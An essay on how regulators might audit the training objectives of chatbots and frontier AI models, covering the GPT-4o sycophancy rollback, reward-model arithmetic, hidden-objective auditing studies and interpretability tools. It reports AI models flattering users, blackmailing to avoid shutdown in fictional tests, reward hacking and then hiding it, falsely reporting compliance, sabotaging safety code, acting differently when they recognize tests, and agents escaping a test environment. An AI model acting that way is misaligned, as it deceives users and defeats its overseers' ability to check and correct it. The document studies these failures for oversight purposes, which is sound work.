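Frontier-model laws focus on catastrophes. The concern about chatbots is that companies may design them to keep people talking, which is closer to the concern about social media feeds.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, turn what users type into responses, develop and approve characters, and test for harm to children. The agency used a power to conduct studies, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

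The question about money is useful because a company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to reward them in training. But a company could also profit from long conversations without training for them, so its business model doesn't establish what its reward function is. The study may also take a while. When the agency used the same power to examine social media and video services, it issued the orders in December 2020 and published its report almost four years later, in September 2024.

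In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. They asked the companies to separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and to let independent auditors test their models and publish the results without the companies' approval. They warned that such outputs might violate existing state laws, but the letter is not legally binding.

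A GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 shows why the training objective matters. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Tests could establish that the model flattered people, but the public learned about the extra reward only because OpenAI disclosed it.

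An early version of California's Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots, would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. The version that took effect in January 2026 dropped that rule. It instead requires companies to have safeguards against suicide and self-harm, and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. Like the time limits in Meta's settlement with the states, these reminders don't change what the system optimizes.

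China's rules on human-like AI do address the objective. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 prohibited providers from having "design goals" of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. The final rules have applied since July 2026. A ban on a goal is easy to evade if officials look only at the stated purpose, because no company will write that it wants to make people dependent. The ban would be more effective if officials could see the rewards used in training. A reward for longer conversations wouldn't prove that the company wanted dependence, but the company would have to explain it. The draft also required a security assessment from services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and officials could use that assessment to ask about rewards.

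In Europe, the Digital Services Act could require providers of large chatbots to assess their products' risks, as social media platforms do. As of early 2026, the Commission had not designated any stand-alone chatbot under the Act. It was considering designating ChatGPT, whose search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million threshold for designation. Grok is already partly covered because it is built into X. The proposed KIDS Act's rule on engagement signals concerns recommendations, so it may not apply to a chatbot's answers.

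### Should developers have to disclose their objectives?

The best argument for disclosure is that the information exists and is hard to get any other way. Developers have to write a reward precisely enough for a computer to apply it, a point Kleinberg and colleagues make about hiring algorithms. Outsiders can test a chatbot for flattery, but they can't determine from a test whether it came from a reward for users' approval, the raters' preferences or something in the text the model was first trained on. These causes need different remedies. A dated record of rewards would also show whether a company changed anything after learning of a problem.

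Companies object that such a record would contain some of their most valuable secrets. Rivals already know the general methods, so a developer's advantage lies largely in details such as which behaviours it rewards and by how much. xAI raised a similar objection in December 2025, when it sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak.

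Trade secrecy is a much better argument against publication than against confidential disclosure. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and California lets developers redact them from published documents if they keep the full version for five years. Draft EU procedures would go further by letting companies under investigation see the case file only through outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Leaks and theft remain possible, and a regulator holding every major developer's reward designs would be an obvious target for hackers. Officials could reduce that danger by inspecting the code at the company and taking away only their notes.

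Mandatory public disclosure would also face constitutional problems in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a description of which answers it rewards is at least as much a matter of opinion as those reports were.

Empty statements seem to me a more serious problem than secrecy. Almost every developer could truthfully write that it optimizes for helpful, honest and safe answers, and a regulator would learn nothing. A false answer can lead to a fine, which encourages companies to be vague. The Office would do better to ask for specific details than for longer answers, such as each source of reward used in the final stages of training, its approximate weight, and the date and reason for any major change. It could also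 ask whether any reward depends on how long people talk, how often they return, or whether they approve of the answer. A company could answer those questions without revealing its whole method, and an inspector could check the answers against the code.

Even a complete answer would be limited evidence of what the model does. In the pricing simulations, programs with the same objective charged either competitive or near-monopoly prices, depending on how they learned. Critics of disclosure can fairly say that regulators with limited staff should spend their time testing models. But nobody outside OpenAI learned from tests why GPT-4o had started to flatter its users, and the company needed to know the cause to fix the problem.

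## How far each kind of evidence works on a frontier model

An inspector who asked for a frontier model's objective function would have to specify which one, because developers train these models in stages and score them differently at each stage. Some scoring rules are short formulas, while others depend on people's ratings, another model's judgment or a long document about how the model should behave.

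### How developers assemble the objective

Training starts with prediction. The model reads a huge amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its error on each token is

error = −ln(probability it gave to the actual next token)

A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error. The developer then usually trains the model the same way on examples of good answers.

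The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes scoring answers on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written principles, and on whether users like them.

| Part of the training | What improves the score | What an inspector would need |
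|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | A high probability for the actual next token | The text, since the formula is always the same |
| Example answers | A high probability for the example | The examples and the instructions to their writers |
| Reward model | Resembling answers that raters preferred | The ratings, the raters' instructions and the reward model |
| Graded tasks | Passing an automatic check, such as a software test | The tasks and the grading program |
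| Written principles | Another model's judgment that the answer follows them | The text, the judging model and its instructions |

A *reward model* learns to score answers from people's choices. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer fits the scores to this formula:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so if both answers flatter the user equally, the reward model learns nothing about flattery from the raters' choice.

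Reinforcement learning then typically maximizes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward *r* for the model's answers *y* to prompts *x*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the model in training, π, differ from those of the starting model, π₀, and is zero if they are the same. The penalty makes the model less likely to produce odd text that happens to score well, and β sets its strength. Some published training methods leave out the penalty.

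The choice of β can matter as much as the reward. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, the flattering answer scored 0.78 and the candid one 0.72 when the thumbs-up prediction had a 40% weight. Suppose these are the only possible answers and the starting model flatters 20% of the time. Maximizing the formula multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.06/β). With the same reward, the trained model flatters 31% of the time if β is 0.1 and 83% of the time if β is 0.02.

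No single line of code contains the model's goal. The training program has a line that maximizes reward, but what earns reward depends on the raters' choices, the reward model's weights, the grading programs, the written principles and the mix of tasks. Twitter's 2023 formula was easier to experiment on because it was applied to predictions that had already been made. Twitter's engineers could change the weight given to replies and see the new order of posts at once, whereas an AI developer who changes a reward has to retrain the model to see the effect.

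### Published principles

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganized its description, the Model Spec, around five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

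This may suit a capable model, which will meet situations that no rule covers, but it makes an auditor's job harder. Auditors can check a formatting rule by counting, but they may disagree about whether an answer showed care. Examples could narrow the disagreement, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Almost any well-behaved model would pass a test built from such examples, whatever its developer had rewarded.

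Anthropic's constitution plays a more direct part in training than Facebook's phrase "meaningful social interactions", which never entered the ranking formula. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for its Claude models, and as directly shaping their behaviour. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices help train a reward model, so a written principle can affect the training reward. The published text still leaves out how the judging model applied each principle and how much the principles counted against other rewards.

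Neither company presents its document as a description of what its models do. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. The gap can be wide. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown.

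The documents are more useful as promises. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec includes commitments about what OpenAI intends in training as well as behaviour that outsiders can measure. Talking to the finished model can't settle whether the company kept a commitment about its intentions. A regulator would have to look at the rewards used in training, just as the Australian court had to look inside Trivago's ranking to judge what its website implied.

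### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's explanation of its flattering GPT-4o model is unusually informative about a frontier developer's rewards, although it doesn't say how they were weighted. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback and memory, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI found that the resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

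Publishing the weights would not have been enough to predict this. Suppose the main reward has 90% of the weight and the predicted chance of a thumbs up has 10%:

| | Candid answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Predicted chance of a thumbs up | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Combined score | 0.789 | 0.801 |

The agreeable answer wins because the two answers get nearly the same main reward but very different ratings. The Trivago experts had the same difficulty when they tried to say how much the fee mattered. An inspector who asks for reward weights should therefore also ask for the separate scores for a large sample of answers.

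OpenAI was also tentative about the cause, calling its account an early assessment and writing that each change "may have played a part". The company could get better evidence by training two copies of the model, one with the rating reward and one without, and comparing how often each flatters people. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend this kind of retraining for hiring algorithms, but it costs far more for a frontier model. An outside auditor could probably afford it only on a smaller model or for a short stretch of training.

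OpenAI's A/B tests before launch were misleading. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged the tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same signal that the new reward had trained the model to increase, so the results were likely to be favorable. Other tests also had good results, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

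That sequence of decisions is the sort of evidence Facebook's leaked papers provided. It shows which measurements OpenAI trusted over its staff's judgment. It also shows how quickly such a mistake spreads. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

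OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. Ryan Lowe, a former employee, was less sure that better tests would be enough. In a comment quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because people don't understand every way it can go wrong. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Milli and colleagues' model of social media ranking supports a middle position, in which a crude signal can deserve some weight if the designers know how it misleads, though OpenAI seems not to have known that well enough in April 2025.

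### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant an objective in a model and test whether auditors can find it. The advantage, as with a simulated market, is that the researchers know the right answer.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even when the reward models are wrong. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The model also acted on some of the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

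Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data matter more, because the fourth team lacked both. The comparison also relies on a single team with such limited access.

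Later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the puzzle 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. If ten independent investigations each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to identify the correct report among up to nine wrong ones.

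Relying on the training data is a worry for real audits because there may be no document that describes a real model's hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the exercise without the data in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Agents given a tool that translates the network's internal activity into text found the hidden aim 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Direct inspection of the network can therefore partly replace the data, but even the better agents usually failed.

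More data did not always help either. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search everything. Agents with full access tended to search the later training data, where they expected to find the cause of bad behaviour, but the revealing documents were in the earlier text. A regulator with access to a developer's whole archive could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

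*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a wider range of targets. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

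| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus making the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering the network's activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. All three used *black-box* tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* tools, which read or change the model's internal activity, did less well overall. This result seems to contradict the exercise by Marks and colleagues because the two studies set different tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues asked the agent to notice a behaviour, while Marks and colleagues asked people to explain why dozens of behaviours occurred together. Conversation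 is much better suited to noticing a behaviour.

The successful black-box tools also required more access than an ordinary customer has. Users of a chat product normally can't remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer, so a developer could block these methods by offering auditors only the public product. The tools worked best on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Most of the improvement disappeared when a model was instead trained on demonstrations and its training also penalized confessions.

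*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes a method that requires still more access, because it involves retraining the model. The method exposed the hidden behaviour in all seven AuditBench models that the researchers tried it on. They had screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts designed to trigger it. A behaviour that appears that often is probably easier to find than one a frontier model would show only rarely.

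Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person and an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not wrongly flag two harmless ones. The three models were not trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

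Outside investigators may not even be able to query the model. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken out of a test environment in July 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that OpenAI told METR its own researchers couldn't either. Like the petrol stations' price records, transcripts can show what happened in great detail. But investigators who can't query the model can't change one fact in a prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

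### When the reward and the behaviour come apart

Even an auditor who could see every reward used in training might not be able to predict the model's behaviour. One reason is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model that learned, in OpenAI's own coding tasks, to end a program early so that the grader recorded success before the tests had run. When the researchers penalized the model for writing about such plans in its reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The grading code was readable in this case, so a careful inspector examining the objective might have spotted the loophole before training began. But frontier developers train on so many tasks that nobody could check every grader by hand.

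Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more subtle case from the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The researchers' translation of its internal activity mentioned misleading a grader, though nothing the model had written did. They then studied similar behaviour in a simpler setting with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that gave a small reward for even ones. It almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they altered its internal activity so that "reward" became "penalty", it gave odd numbers more often.

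A frontier model responds to what it infers the reward to be, which may differ from the reward in the developer's code. It might cheat when it wrongly infers that cheating is rewarded, or behave well only when it infers that someone is checking. An audit of the code would miss both possibilities.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour far from the original task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly behaved well elsewhere.

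The graders were the same in both versions, so the difference came from what the model had read about the cheating. In the pricing experiments with GPT-4, a different ending to the instructions similarly changed prices although the goal stayed the same. An inspector therefore needs the training prompts as well as the rewards. Because MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately taught the model how to cheat, the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary models.

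### Looking inside the network

Reading a model's internal activity might avoid some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on what the developer intended or what the model writes. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two more models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other predicts the activation from that text alone. The pair is trained to make the predicted numbers as close as possible to the originals.

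Researchers have already used the tool to trace one odd behaviour to its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activations kept referring to the user's supposed native language long before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. Inspecting the reward formula would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the training examples.

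It also provides evidence that models recognize tests. Anthropic tested whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, and 16% of the time it found signs that Claude recognized the test, although Claude never said so. On a popular coding benchmark the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. Hartline and colleagues worried that a firm might write pricing software to behave well during an inspection, and an AI model might behave this way even if no one at the company intended it.

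The translations regularly include details about the conversation that a reader can check and find to be invented, so their claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check directly, also deserve caution. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when researchers started training from entirely implausible descriptions, the tool recovered the activations almost as accurately as before, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate recovery is a proxy for a true explanation and does not guarantee one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from sensible summaries, look for themes that recur, and confirm important findings by other methods.

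Anthropic's interpretability team had been trying to explain all of a network's mechanisms. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team shifted partly out of urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable record. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations as part of its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

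Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. He found that after ordinary improvements to an image model's design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it holds for language models, understanding what each neuron responds to is not the same as knowing what the whole model will pursue in a new situation. For now, regulators cannot get a direct readout of a model's goals from its developer.

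### Proposals for auditing objectives

Gilbert and colleagues proposed a record for this problem in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A developer would write down what the system optimizes, why the designers chose that goal, which alternatives they considered, how they would notice harmful effects, and when they would review the design. The developer would add an entry whenever the reward or the system's environment changed. The paper includes examples for a game-playing program, a film recommender and traffic control.

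A Reward Report for GPT-4o would have included an April 2025 entry on the thumbs-up reward, ideally naming excessive agreement as a risk and specifying a test for it. Annex XI of the EU AI Act already requires developers to record the reasons for key design choices, so Reward Reports would mostly add detail and a history of changes. Their weakness is that the developer writes them. OpenAI's staff might have overlooked the risk of excessive agreement or described it as small, as TikTok did with some of the risks of its feed.

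*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) recommends giving auditors two further kinds of access. White-box access would let them read activations, trace how inputs affect outputs and retrain the model. *Outside-the-box* access would give them information about how the developer built the model, including training code, data, documentation and internal test results. To protect the developer's secrets, auditors could work on its premises or submit their analysis to run on its computers.

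AuditBench slightly weakens the case for white-box tools, since prompting produced the best results. The case for outside-the-box access is unaffected, because that access was decisive in the exercise by Marks and colleagues and is the only kind that includes the rewards. An auditor with the network's weights but no training records would be like an inspector who had a hiring program's screener but not its trainer. Developers can fairly answer that training records are more sensitive than a finished model's outputs, and that a leak could help a rival for years.

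*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes outside audits of whole companies. It defines four *AI Assurance Levels*. The lowest is a limited review that largely takes a company's information on trust, and the highest is meant to give confidence even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper suggests the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second for the most advanced ones in the near future. A company-wide audit could catch what an audit of one model would miss, such as a reward that staff tried and abandoned, or an internal model that never reaches customers.

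Readers can also use the levels to judge how far to trust a favourable audit. Guidehouse's reports on Meta's housing ads, for example, relied on totals that Meta had supplied, and a simple "pass" would conceal this. The proposal doesn't say who would pay for audits, and an auditor that depends on five or six wealthy clients may hesitate to fail one of them.

### Should auditors examine objectives or outcomes?

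The argument for regulating outcomes is that people care about them, and that the same objective can produce very different results. Meta's Variance Reduction System is the best precedent, because the government could limit the skew in housing ads without knowing its cause. An official made a similar point about testing TikTok's feed. An outcome rule would also leave AI developers free to change their methods, which they do constantly, and would be harder to satisfy with a well-worded document.

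An outcome rule needs an agreed measurement. For housing ads, regulators could compare the audience that saw an ad with the audience eligible to see it. No comparable benchmark exists for how much a chatbot should agree with its users or how often it may deceive them. Without one, auditors have to rely on whatever tests somebody has thought of, and these can miss problems. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-4o extensively but not for flattery.

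Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. An auditor who runs 10,000 test conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it once. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it will happen about 5,000 times a week. The auditor's chance is lower if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

Auditors can use the training objective to decide what to test. If they learn that a developer has started to reward approval, they can test for flattery, and if they find a loophole in a grader, they can test whether the model uses it. They can also examine the objective before training has finished, and changing the reward at that stage is much easier than withdrawing a product later.

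Critics of this approach reasonably object that rewards that look harmless could give false reassurance. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations had a lawful objective and still learned to overcharge. A regulator that approved the rewards in advance might also find it awkward to punish the developer later for what the model did. Both objections are much weaker if the regulator uses its review of the objective to choose tests, rather than to certify the model as safe, and the developer remains responsible for the results.

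The balance between kinds of evidence should also depend on who is asking and what the risk is. A housing authority that wants fair access to ads can set a limit on disparities in who sees them and measure whether the platform stays within it. A court deciding whether a company deliberately made its chatbot hard to leave needs to know what the company rewarded, because the same behaviour could have come from a mistake. For a model that might help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, auditors should not wait for harm to occur, so they have to combine tests, training records and inspection of the model's internals, even though each is unreliable. They would learn most by working on the same version of the model with the same dated records, which requires the developer to keep old reward models and graders after it stops using them.
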